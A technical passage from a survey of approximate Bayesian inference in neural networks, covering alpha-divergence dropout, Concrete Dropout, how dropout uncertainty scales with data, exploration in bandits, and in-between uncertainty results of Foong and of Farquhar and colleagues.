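As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the $\alpha$-divergence becomes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the noise level of Gaussian dropout.) At $\alpha = 0.5$, the divergence is proportional to the squared Hellinger distance, which is symmetric in $p$ and $q$.

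*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that when a factorised Gaussian is fitted to a correlated Gaussian, the fitted variances increase with $\alpha$. For two weights with a correlation of 0.9, the fitted variance is 0.19 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.44 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and the correct 1 at $\alpha = 1$.

They also proved that a factorised fit can match at most one of three quantities: the variances of the individual weights, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume the distribution occupies. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ matches the precisions. The forward KL matches the variances but overstates the determinant in the example, giving 1 when the true value is 0.19, more than five times the true value. The fit at $\alpha = 0.5$ gives exactly 0.19. In higher dimensions, the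 value of $\alpha$ that matches the determinant depends on the number of weights and their correlations, so it can't be fixed in advance.

With a larger $\alpha$, the peaks must be farther apart before the best Gaussian covers only one of them. For the mixture with peaks at −4 and 4, the best Gaussian at $\alpha = 0.5$ is a wide one centred between them, with variance about 16. Its divergence is 0.94, compared with 1.17 for a Gaussian on one peak. When the peaks are at −6 and 6, the best Gaussian again covers only one.

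### Alpha-divergences for dropout

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, applied $\alpha$-divergences to dropout, which they say can severely underestimate uncertainty. Existing methods for $\alpha$-divergences had to evaluate the density of $q$ at every sampled set of weights. For dropout, a batch of 100 examples with 10 masks each would involve a thousand sets of network weights. Li and Gal rearranged the objective so that the density of $q$ appears only in a KL term, which weight decay approximates as before. The rearrangement is accurate when $\alpha$ is small compared with the number of training examples.

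The result is a new loss function. For each training example, run the network with $K$ random masks and call the ordinary losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$. The example then contributes

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\alpha \ell_k}\right),$$

and weight decay is added to the total. With $K = 1$ the logarithm and exponential cancel and leave ordinary dropout training. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the expression becomes the plain average of the losses. At $\alpha = 1$, for a classifier, it is the negative logarithm of the average probability given to the correct class.

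Suppose two masks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The contribution is 1.20 as $\alpha$ approaches 0, 0.92 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.69 at $\alpha = 1$. If both masks gave 0.5, the contribution would be 0.69 for every $\alpha$. The usual objective, where $\alpha$ approaches 0, therefore penalises disagreement between masks even when their average prediction is unchanged. At $\alpha = 1$ this penalty disappears, so the network can learn weights whose predictions vary more from one mask to the next.

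Li and Gal tested $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1 with ten masks per example. On standard regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer, the non-zero values clearly improved test log-likelihood and left the squared error about the same. The best dropout model beat a factorised Gaussian on almost every dataset and matched HMC on some. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers also did worst at $\alpha = 0$, but with a convolutional network, $\alpha = 0$ did better than 1 and about as well as 0.5.

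The extra passes take time. On a larger MNIST network at $\alpha = 1$, training with one mask, which is ordinary dropout, reached 98.8% accuracy fastest, and more masks didn't raise the accuracy. Ten masks did improve the log-likelihood from −600 to −500 after about 3,000 seconds. A hundred masks took much longer to reach the same value.

Better test likelihood doesn't mean that $q$ is closer to the posterior, because at $\alpha = 1$ the training objective is itself a predictive log-likelihood. A coin makes the difference plain. Suppose a model allows only two settings, one in which heads has probability 0.9 and one in which it has 0.1, with equal prior probability. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the posterior odds are $9^{20}$ to 1 in favour of the first setting. The objective at $\alpha = 1$ instead gives the first setting a probability of 0.62, because that mixture predicts heads about 60%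 of the time. Its predictions are much better than the posterior's. As a description of which setting the data support, it is badly wrong. (The model is misspecified here, since neither setting fits the coin, but the same is true of most networks.)

*Alpha-Divergences in Variational Dropout* (2017) derived a similar bound for variational dropout, the version with Gaussian noise. Later work by Margossian and colleagues made the limits of the approach clearer. On six test distributions, five of them non-Gaussian, the predicted ordering of variances failed on three, although the ordering of entropies held on all six. They could optimise the $\alpha$-divergences only on low-dimensional targets, even with 10,000 draws from $q$ at every step, because the estimates become very noisy as the dimension grows or $\alpha$ approaches 1. For the forward KL, they took the means and variances from the long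 sampling runs that variational inference is supposed to make unnecessary.

Li and Gal's loss is practical for large networks because it averages over masks one example at a time and never estimates the divergence over all the weights together. Margossian and colleagues cite Dhaka et al. (2021), who argue that in high dimensions it is easier to improve the fit by enlarging the approximating family and keeping $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ than by switching to certain other divergences.

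## Does dropout's uncertainty shrink as data accumulate?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate. A Gaussian with adjustable widths can narrow in response, even if it ends up too narrow, but Bernoulli dropout has no width to adjust. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer objected in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the spread of dropout's predictions depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weights, not on the amount of data.

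### One weight, any number of observations

Take the one-weight regression again, this time with every input equal to 1, so that each observation is the weight $w$ plus noise of variance 1. Train it with dropout and no weight decay. Each pass predicts the learned value $m$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the squared error for an observation $y$, averaged over the masks, is

$$p\,(y-m)^2 + (1-p)\,y^2 .$$

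Only the first term depends on $m$, and its sum over the data is smallest when $m$ equals the mean of the observations. Suppose this mean is 2, the true weight, and $p = 0.9$. The dropout weight then has a mean of 1.8 and, as before, a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$, regardless of the number of observations.

With a standard normal prior, the exact posterior after $n$ observations has variance $1/(n+1)$. Its standard deviation falls from 0.10 at 100 observations to 0.01 at 10,000, so dropout's spread goes from six times too wide to sixty times too wide.

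If the true weight is 0.2 instead, dropout's standard deviation falls to 0.06, while the exact posterior's is the same as before. At 100 observations, dropout is too narrow (0.06 against 0.10). Beyond about 280 observations, the exact posterior's standard deviation is below 0.06, so dropout is too wide. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) also found, in theory and in experiments, that the uncertainty estimate varies with the dropout rate and the value the network is estimating.

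The appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* analyzes a version in which the prediction is the sum of the weights of $d$ units. The prediction's standard deviation divided by its mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(dp)}$. At $p = 0.9$, this ratio is a third with one unit and a thirtieth with 100 units. It shrinks as units are added but doesn't depend on the amount of data.

### What Osband and colleagues proved

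Their lemma covers any network, loss $L$ and regulariser $R$. Suppose training at a fixed dropout rate finds parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mask},\,(x,y)}\big[L(x,y\,|\,\theta,\text{mask})\big] + R(\theta),$$

where the average runs over random masks and over the dataset. Then duplicating the whole dataset, any number of times, leaves the distribution of dropout's predictions unchanged. The proof is immediate, because duplication changes neither the average loss nor $R$.

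The lemma requires a regulariser that stays the same as the dataset grows. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, a fixed prior and noise level imply weight decay proportional to $1/N$, so strictly speaking the lemma doesn't apply to their objective. Even so, dropout's uncertainty doesn't shrink in the one-weight model. With the standard normal prior included, the learned value is $n/(n+1)$ times the mean of the data, so going from 100 observations to 10,000 raises dropout's standard deviation slightly, from 0.594 to 0.600.

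These models treat every observation as independent, so their exact posteriors narrow when the data are duplicated. One can also object that copies of old data shouldn't make anyone more certain, and Osband and colleagues themselves call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but the one-weight example gives the same result with fresh data.

### Why the width is stuck

When a Gaussian is fitted to the same one-weight posterior, the entropy term widens the fit and a penalty on spread, which grows with the data, narrows it. The two effects balance at the posterior's exact variance, $1/(n+1)$.

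Dropout has no such balance, because with $p$ and the component width $s$ fixed, the entropy of $q$ does not depend on the learned weights. The penalty for spread is still $\tfrac{n}{2}p(1-p)m^2$, but the fit can reduce it only by shrinking $m$, which makes the predictions worse. The penalty for worse predictions also grows in proportion to $n$, so the best value of $m$ stays the same however many observations arrive, and the mean prediction stays at 1.8, ten per cent too low.

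Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) concede in *Concrete Dropout* that, at a fixed dropout rate, a network can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and that it would need weights of exactly zero to eliminate it. They call this a degeneracy.

### What happens in real networks

Unlike the one-weight model, a network with many units can share a prediction among them, so that losing a few changes little. Dropout can then understate uncertainty. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, fitted a dropout network to twenty noisy points and found that its uncertainty collapsed to almost zero wherever there were data. They suspect that, in general, every dropout sample from a large network trained to convergence may end up passing through every data point, including outliers.

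Tests that vary the size of the training set give mixed results. *BatchEnsemble* (2020), which introduced an efficient form of ensemble, measured how much the members disagreed when trained on all, half or a fifth of the data. Disagreement among dropout samples was the same each time. *B-BACN* (2023) used MC dropout to find cracks in photographs and reported that the epistemic variance did not fall steadily towards zero with more data, although it comes closer to doing so on toy problems.

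By contrast, *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) found that dropout's epistemic uncertainty on MNIST fell as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it rose and fell irregularly, but the uncertainty of ensembles did too, so dropout alone can't explain the irregularity.

The fall on MNIST doesn't necessarily contradict the lemma's message, because a classifier's probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. Suppose two passes give a class scores of 1.33 and 2.67, which a sigmoid converts to probabilities of 0.79 and 0.94. If more training makes all the scores five times larger, the gap between them also grows fivefold, but the probabilities become 0.999 and 1.000. The two probabilities are now almost equal, even though the relative spread of the scores hasn't changed.

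### Choosing the rate on held-out data

However, $p$ doesn't have to stay fixed. According to *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), people usually choose the rate that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood; they can choose it again when they have more data.

*Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found a keep probability of 0.9 best for every architecture it tried on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, even 0.9 did badly, and the paper used 0.95. Its criteria were accuracy, log-likelihood and a small gap between training and test results, none of which measures closeness to the posterior. *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that changing the dropout rate at a fixed weight decay also changes the implied prior.

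Held-out likelihood is a poor check on epistemic variance because it depends on the total variance, which includes noise. At 10,000 observations in the one-weight model, the correct epistemic variance is 0.0001 and the noise variance is 1, so a tenfold error in the epistemic variance would barely change the likelihood.

Even the right standard deviation would be of little use there. To give a weight of 2 a standard deviation of 0.01, dropout has to drop it about once in 40,000 passes. A hundred passes would almost certainly all give exactly 2, so their measured spread would be zero.

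### Learning the rate in a linear model

If $p$ is a parameter of $q$, the ELBO can determine it. Gal analysed this case for linear regression in *Deep Insights*. The coin-toss entropy $H(p)$ pushes $p$ towards 0.5, while the likelihood pushes towards dropping less. Gal proved that as the data grow without limit, the likelihood dominates and the optimal keep probability goes to 1 (provided every input varies or is non-zero), so $q$ shrinks to a single point.

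That answers the objection in the limit, but it leaves open how fast the spread shrinks. For the model with $d$ units that add up to the prediction, the calculation is short. Let $\bar y$ be the mean of the data and leave out weight decay, which has little effect here. Setting the derivative of the ELBO with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{n\,\bar y^2}{2\,\big(1+(d-1)p\big)^2}.$$

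With $\bar y = 2$, the standard deviations of the prediction are:

| Observations | Exact posterior | $p=0.9$, 1 unit | $p=0.9$, 1,000 units | $p$ learned, 1 unit | $p$ learned, 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.021 | practically 0 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.021 | practically 0 | 0.061 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.021 | practically 0 | 0.019 |

The exact posterior's standard deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and learning $p$ doesn't come close to that rate with either one unit or 1,000. With one unit, the uncertainty shrinks far too fast. The chance of dropping falls exponentially in $n$, and after only ten observations the standard deviation is below 0.001, compared with an exact value of 0.30. With 1,000 units, the entropy term is a thousand times as strong and dropping any one unit changes the fit very little, so $p$ stays near 0.5 until $n$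 is on the order of $d^2$.

The strength of the entropy term in large models may also explain why the ELBO and the test likelihood were highest at different dropout rates in one of Gal's experiments. When he repeated the experiment with 50 million data points, both were highest at the same rate.

### Concrete Dropout

Gal and colleagues turned this idea into a practical method for deep networks. Each layer has its own keep probability $p$, and the training loss includes the usual weight decay and a $-H(p)$ term for each of the layer's inputs. Both terms are divided by the number of training examples, so their influence weakens as data accumulate.

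The difficulty is the gradient. A mask entry is either 0 or 1, so a small change in $p$ usually doesn't change it at all, and an alternative gradient estimate that works with discrete draws turned out to be too noisy. Concrete Dropout therefore replaces each entry with a smooth approximation. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

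with a "temperature" $t$ of 0.1. At $p = 0.9$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives almost exactly 1 and $u = 0.05$ gives 0.0006. Only values of $u$ close to 0.1 land in between, and about 92% of draws fall within 0.01 of either 0 or 1. Since $\tilde z$ varies smoothly with $p$, ordinary gradient descent can now adjust $p$ along with the weights.

Learned dropout rates fall as data accumulates. Gal and colleagues fitted networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to noisy points along a straight line. The dropout rate was close to 0.5 in every layer with 10 points, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic uncertainty also fell, though not by much. Its standard deviation went from about 1.1 to about 0.6 in the version of this experiment in *Deep Insights*. For an ordinary straight-line fit, a thousand times as much data would cut the standard deviation by a factor of about 32. The comparison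 is rough because a network is more flexible than a line, but the slow decline is what we would expect from the calculation for 1,000 units.

On MNIST, the learned dropout probability fell to zero in the first two layers as the training set grew, and changed little in the later layers. Larger networks learned higher dropout probabilities. Accuracy was 98.6%, the same as with hand-tuned dropout. In a large network for labelling road scenes, the learned probabilities improved calibration.

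So Concrete Dropout removes the condition the lemma depends on and moves the spread in the right direction, but it doesn't make the spread correct. Osband and colleagues point out that it has no guarantee on how quickly the approximation improves or how far it remains from exact inference. It also learns a single dropout rate for a whole layer, even if the data constrain the units in that layer very differently.

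### Exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error needs its uncertainty to shrink at the right time. In Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933, the agent draws one model from its posterior and takes the best action under that model. The agent tries different actions while its posterior is wide and settles on one as the posterior narrows. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always acting optimally.

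If the spread of its samples never shrinks, an agent using Thompson sampling never settles on the best action. Suppose one slot machine pays out half the time and another 60% of the time. If each machine has its own $d$-unit model, with $d = 100$ and $p = 0.5$, Thompson sampling by dropout still chooses the worse machine on about 10% of pulls after a million pulls. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that regret in such a problem grows linearly with time at any fixed dropout rate, whereas reasonable posterior approximations give logarithmic growth. The proof's lower bound is tiny for large networks, since it counts only the draws in which every unit for the better machine is dropped. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that Thompson sampling with dropout led to under-exploitation in Gal and Ghahramani's earlier work.

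The opposite failure is settling on one action too early. In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) designed the wheel bandit to test for this. At each step the agent sees a random point in a disc of radius 1 and picks one of five actions. Action 1 gives an average reward of 1.2 everywhere. The other four give an average of 1.0, except outside an inner circle of radius $\delta$, where one of them gives 50. The quadrant determines which one. With $\delta = 0.95$, fewer than a tenth of the points offer the large reward, and an agent that settles on action 1 will miss it.

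Dropout with a keep probability of 0.8 did worse on the wheel than a plain network that always took the action it rated best. A version tuned on another dataset beat the plain networks but was not competitive with the best method, exact Bayesian linear regression on the network's last hidden layer. A plausible reason is that dropout's spread scales with its predictions, so a network that has seen only rewards near 1 will seldom produce a sample near 50. But bootstrapped networks, each trained on a random part of the data, also failed on the wheel.

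On problems built from real datasets, which needed less exploration, the untuned version had an average rank of 30.5 (lower is better), the plain network 28.7, and the best tuned version 20.3. Riquelme and colleagues didn't test a network that used dropout only in training, so the gain may come from better predictions rather than better exploration.

Osband and colleagues used a harder test, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right at all $N$ steps, and receives a small penalty for each move. Random exploration needs about $2^N$ attempts to find the reward. Dropout failed on the larger problems even after the researchers tuned its rate and how often it drew new masks. The task also requires an agent to expect rewards it has never seen, so the failure isn't evidence about shrinkage alone. An ensemble of 20 networks solved the task, but only after the researchers added a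 fixed random function to each network's output to supply that expectation.

*Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2018) compared learned and fixed dropout rates on a simulated casino task. Total regret was 1,258 with Concrete Dropout, which learns the rate, 1,536 with a fixed rate, and 2,718 with an agent that explored by occasionally acting at random. In the experiment by Gal and colleagues, an agent learned to balance a pendulum on a cart. Concrete Dropout lowered the dropout rates and the epistemic uncertainty as episodes accumulated, but the reward only equalled that of a fixed rate chosen by search. Newer work on exploration, such as *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), uses bootstrapped ensembles and explicit priors instead.

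## How do these approximations distort uncertainty between data points?

A network's predictions depend only on the function its weights produce, so a $q$ that is far from the posterior can still give the same predictions as the posterior. For example, the 50! ways of ordering a layer's 50 hidden units all give the same function. If the posterior consisted of 50! well-separated copies of one peak, a $q$ that matched a single copy would have a KL divergence of ln 50!, or about 148, but its predictions would be identical to the posterior's.

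The reverse can also happen. A $q$ with the right mean and variance for every weight can give the wrong uncertainty for predictions if it leaves out correlations. Take a network with one input $x$ and three ReLU units, whose outputs are $\psi(x+1)$, $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x-1)$, where $\psi(a) = \max(0,a)$. Let their outgoing weights be $s$, $-2s$ and $s$, with $s$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. For any $x$ below −1 or above 1, the three contributions cancel and the output is zero. In between, the output is $s(1-|x|)$, a triangular bump of random height. That is a sensible state of knowledge for someone who has seen the function on both sides of a gap but not inside it. Now keep the variances of the weights (1, 4 and 1) and make the weights independent:

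| Input $x$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance, correlated weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output variance, independent weights | 0 | 1 | 8 | 26 |

Independent weights cannot cancel each other's variation, so their variances must shrink to make the output certain at $x = 1$. This also removes the uncertainty in the gap between data points, because the output variance at $x = 0$ is then at most a quarter of the variance at $x = 1$.

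In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) call higher uncertainty in a gap between data points "in-between uncertainty". They judge an approximation by its predictions and set two criteria. The approximating family must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and the method must then find it.

### Networks with one hidden layer

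For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Foong and colleagues proved a limit on each family:

- **Factorised Gaussian.** Take two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. At any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the output variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. The same holds on a line parallel to one of the input axes, with the point where that coordinate is zero in place of the origin.
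- **MC dropout, with inputs not dropped.** The output variance is a convex function of the input, so between any two inputs it never exceeds the larger of their variances.

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both inputs, it can be at most 0.14 between them with the factorised Gaussian and at most 0.1 with dropout.

The dropout proof is short. Let hidden unit $i$ have incoming weights $u_i$, offset $v_i$ and outgoing weight $m_i$, and let $z_i$ be its dropout mask, with keep probability $p$. The output is

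$$f(x) = b + \sum_i z_i\, m_i\, \psi(a_i(x)), \qquad a_i(x) = u_i\cdot x + v_i .$$

Because dropout leaves the inputs alone, only the masks are random. They are independent, each with variance $p(1-p)$, so the variances of the terms add:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) = p(1-p)\sum_i m_i^2\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 .$$

The function $\psi(a)^2$ is zero for negative $a$ and $a^2$ for positive $a$. Its slope never decreases, so it is convex. For any inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1, $a_i(tx + (1-t)x') = t\,a_i(x) + (1-t)\,a_i(x')$, and convexity gives

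$$\psi\big(a_i(tx+(1-t)x')\big)^2 \le t\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + (1-t)\,\psi(a_i(x'))^2 .$$

Multiplying by $p(1-p)m_i^2$, which is never negative, and summing over the units gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(tx+(1-t)x') \le t\,\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) + (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}\,f(x'),$$

which is the definition of convexity.

The proof holds for any weights and any dropout rate, so a better optimiser, another prior or a learned rate cannot restore the missing uncertainty. An $\alpha$-divergence cannot restore it either, since it only changes which member of the family training selects. Foong and colleagues note in their supplement that the result covers any non-linearity whose square is convex. This excludes tanh, whose square levels off at 1 and so is not convex.

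With a factorised Gaussian, the weights into the hidden units are also random. If those weights are held fixed, the argument above still applies, so this part of the variance is convex. The rest of the variance comes from the randomness of the incoming weights. On the lines in the theorem, each hidden unit contributes at least as much of this remaining variance at one of the two endpoints as at the point between them. That endpoint can differ between units, so the bound is the sum of the variances at both endpoints.

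### Two clusters of data

Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so convexity alone isn't a fault. The theorems matter only if a network's exact posterior is more uncertain in the gap between data points.

Foong and colleagues fitted a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 50 units to two clusters of points, one around (−1, −1) and one around (1, 1). As references, they used 250,000 HMC samples and the Gaussian process that the network approaches at infinite width. The references were almost indistinguishable, and both gave much higher uncertainty near the origin than near the data. With the factorised Gaussian and MC dropout, uncertainty was as low in the middle of the gap as at the clusters.

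The line joining these clusters runs through the origin, where the theorem constrains the Gaussian. Foong and colleagues also tested pairs of clusters at random positions in five dimensions. The theorem for the Gaussian doesn't cover the lines between those pairs, but both approximations still often gave lower uncertainty in the gap than at the data.

### What a second hidden layer can represent

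The limits disappear with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate arbitrarily closely any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a closed, bounded region. This holds for factorised Gaussians and for dropout at any dropout rate, again provided that inputs are not dropped.

The construction for the Gaussian needs only two units in the second hidden layer to produce a target mean $g(x)$ and a target variance $h(x)$. All the weights up to this layer have almost no variance, so the two units compute nearly fixed functions. One unit outputs $g(x)$ plus a constant that keeps the output positive, and its outgoing weight is almost exactly 1. The other outputs $\sqrt{h(x)}$, and its outgoing weight has mean 0 and variance 1. The final offset removes the constant, so the network's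 output has mean $g(x)$ and variance $h(x)$.

Dropout cannot make a single weight certain, but averaging many copies of a unit suppresses the noise. The construction produces variance by using two units with the same output and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel on average, but the difference between their masks has variance $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.95$, both units must output 3.2 to give the prediction a standard deviation of 1.

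Gal and Ghahramani's derivation calls for dropout before every layer of weights, including the first, but dropping the inputs brings back a restriction. Suppose the network has a single input. Dropout sets it to zero in a fraction $1-p$ of passes, and in those passes any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ give the same output under the same masks. Foong and colleagues deduced that if the standard deviation is below $\varepsilon$ at both inputs, the mean predictions can differ by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{2/(1-p)}$. With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.63. Such a network therefore can't predict −1 at one training point and 1 at another with a standard deviation below 0.1 at both, however deep it is.

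A pass drops all $D$ inputs with probability $(1-p)^D$, so the bound for most pairs of points weakens quickly as $D$ grows, but it stays just as tight for two points that differ in a single input.

### What training finds

The theorem for two hidden layers shows that the family meets its criterion, at least for the mean and variance at each input. It doesn't cover correlations between predictions at different inputs or show which member of the family training will find.

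Foong and colleagues tested this on the two clusters with networks of one to ten hidden layers, each 50 units wide. At 300 points along the line between the clusters, they divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the approximation's. HMC gave ratios close to 1 for one and two hidden layers, but they didn't run it on deeper networks because they couldn't be sure it would converge. The factorised Gaussian and dropout often gave standard deviations about a tenth of the Gaussian process's in the gap and somewhat larger than the Gaussian process's at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. A prior with smaller variance made both methods less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the clusters.

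The excess uncertainty at the data agrees with what Odgers and colleagues proved for factorised Gaussians in linear regression. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) also reports the missing uncertainty in the gap, for dropout networks with two hidden layers.

Foong and colleagues tested whether the optimiser was missing a better solution. They first fitted networks with two hidden layers directly to the right mean and variance functions. They then switched to the variational objective in steps of a tenth and trained for another 100,000 iterations. The in-between uncertainty disappeared again, which suggests that the objective is at least partly responsible.

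One possible reason is that the Gaussian construction needs nearly certain weights in its early layers, and the KL term penalizes certainty. Narrowing one weight to a hundredth of the prior's standard deviation adds about 4.1 to the KL term, so narrowing all 2,500 weights between two layers of 50 units would add about 10,000.

With dropout, the pair of cancelling units leaves the mean prediction unchanged, but it adds variance at any training input where its output isn't zero and increases the weight decay penalty. Setting the pair's outgoing weights to zero therefore always improves the objective. At a fixed dropout rate, no term in the objective rewards uncertainty between data points, so any uncertainty there is a by-product of fitting the data.

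### Choosing which points to label

In active learning, a model selects which examples to label next, usually those it is least certain about. Foong and colleagues tried this on Naval, a ship-propulsion dataset with 11,934 points and 14 inputs. They started each model with five randomly chosen labeled points, then added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the point with the highest predictive variance. They compared the results with those from adding 50 points at random.

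| Root-mean-square test error | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Factorised Gaussian, active | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Factorised Gaussian, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout, active | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

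Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1, so the factorised Gaussian with one hidden layer learned almost nothing from the labels chosen by active learning. With randomly chosen labels, its error was 0.15. Adding layers reduced the harm from active learning, but none of the deeper Gaussian fits matched that 0.15 with either way of choosing labels. Apart from the Gaussian process, only dropout with three hidden layers clearly gained from active learning, by about a tenth.

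The points in the Naval dataset form clusters at different distances from the origin. The one-layer Gaussian never selected points to label from the clusters nearest the origin, which lie between the others, and selected too often from those far out. Dropout's uncertainty did not fall in clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept selecting points from them. HMC would have been too slow to rerun after every label, so the evidence that exact inference would have succeeded comes from the infinitely wide network.

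### Can depth replace correlations?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, are more optimistic about factorised Gaussians. They argue that a deep network can produce correlated predictions even when the distribution over its weights has no correlations.

Even when a linear network's individual weights are independent, the overall weights from its input to its outputs can be correlated. Suppose one hidden unit receives the input through weight $a$ and feeds two outputs through weights $c_1$ and $c_2$. The overall weights are $c_1a$ and $c_2a$, which share the factor $a$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both almost certainly 1, the overall weights are almost perfectly correlated.

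Farquhar and colleagues proved that with three layers of weights, every pair of entries in the overall matrix can be correlated. They partly extended this to networks of leaky ReLU units, which have a small, nonzero slope for negative inputs. They do not claim that depth reproduces every possible covariance. A Gaussian with full covariance over a 16 × 16 matrix has 33,152 parameters, while three factorised layers of that size have 1,536.

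They also strengthened the result for two hidden layers. If the network is wide enough, a factorised Gaussian over its weights can match the whole predictive distribution at each input, not just its mean and variance. Like Foong and colleagues, they proved only that such a $q$ exists, and they warn that it may have a very low ELBO.

In one experiment on how much factorising worsens the approximation in practice, they drew HMC samples for networks with about 1,000 weights on a simple two-class problem, then fitted one peak of the samples with a full-covariance Gaussian and with a factorised one. The factorised fit was much worse in shallow networks, but the gap nearly vanished with depth. This is direct evidence that some peaks of a deep network's posterior are nearly factorised. But each chain started from a factorised variational solution, so the peaks it explored may be unusually well suited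 to a factorised fit. The results for the deepest ReLU networks are also doubtful, because the accuracy of the samples fell from 99% with one hidden layer to 75% with ten.

Farquhar and colleagues compared published ImageNet results for SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to weight settings collected during training. One large network reached 78.6% accuracy with either a factorised or a correlated Gaussian. Its calibration error was more than twice as high with the factorised version (0.046 against 0.020), though they describe that version's calibration as only marginally worse. Another network showed the same pattern, with calibration errors of 0.057 and 0.028. At this scale, correlations seem to matter little for accuracy and rather more for calibration.

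Farquhar and colleagues also replied directly to the work on in-between uncertainty. They make several fair points about the theorem for factorised Gaussians:

- It applies to regression outputs and to a classifier's scores, but not to the classifier's decisions.
- It covers only certain lines. Extending it to a box around the origin means adding up the variances at all the corners. With ten inputs there are 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be 1,024 times the average at the corners.
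- It says nothing about networks with more than one hidden layer.

To counter the idea that the problem persists with depth, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units on two separated groups of 750 points. The network was visibly more uncertain in the gap, though less so than HMC. This was a single training run, and they had tried temperatures between 0.1 and 100 to find a suitable balance between the prior and the data. Foong and colleagues did not adjust the temperature. The example shows that a deep factorised fit can have some in-between uncertainty, but not that the plain ELBO produces it.

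The two groups' theorems are compatible, but the groups disagree about how well training works in deep networks. Foong and colleagues compared predictions with a reference posterior, which restricted them to small regression problems with few inputs. Farquhar and colleagues studied much larger classifiers, where no such reference was available, so they relied on good test scores instead. A model can score well on a benchmark without resembling its exact posterior, so the ImageNet results don't establish whether the uncertainty between data points is right.

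### Wide networks that ignore the data

Both existence theorems may need very wide networks, but Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that as the width grows, the predictions of the best factorised Gaussian converge to those of the prior. The theorem holds for any fixed dataset and any depth. It assumes Gaussian observation noise, independent Gaussian priors scaled so that the outputs stay finite, and an odd activation function ($\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$), such as tanh. It also covers the sigmoid, which is odd apart from a constant offset.

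A linear network shows where the problem comes from. Let $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_m b_m a_m x$, with $M$ hidden units and a standard Gaussian prior on every weight, and suppose that fitting the data requires an average slope of 1. Under a factorised $q$, the average of $b_m a_m$ is the product of the two means, so the fit must move the means away from zero to get this slope. This adds at least $\sqrt M$ to the KL term. A $q$ with correlations could instead leave every mean at zero and give each pair $a_m, b_m$ a correlation of $1/\sqrt M$, which adds only about 0.5 in total. With 10,000 units, the factorised $q$ therefore adds at least 100, compared with about 0.5 for the correlated one. The improvement in log-likelihood from the right slope is the same at every width, so beyond some width the factorised fit has a higher ELBO if it leaves the means at zero.

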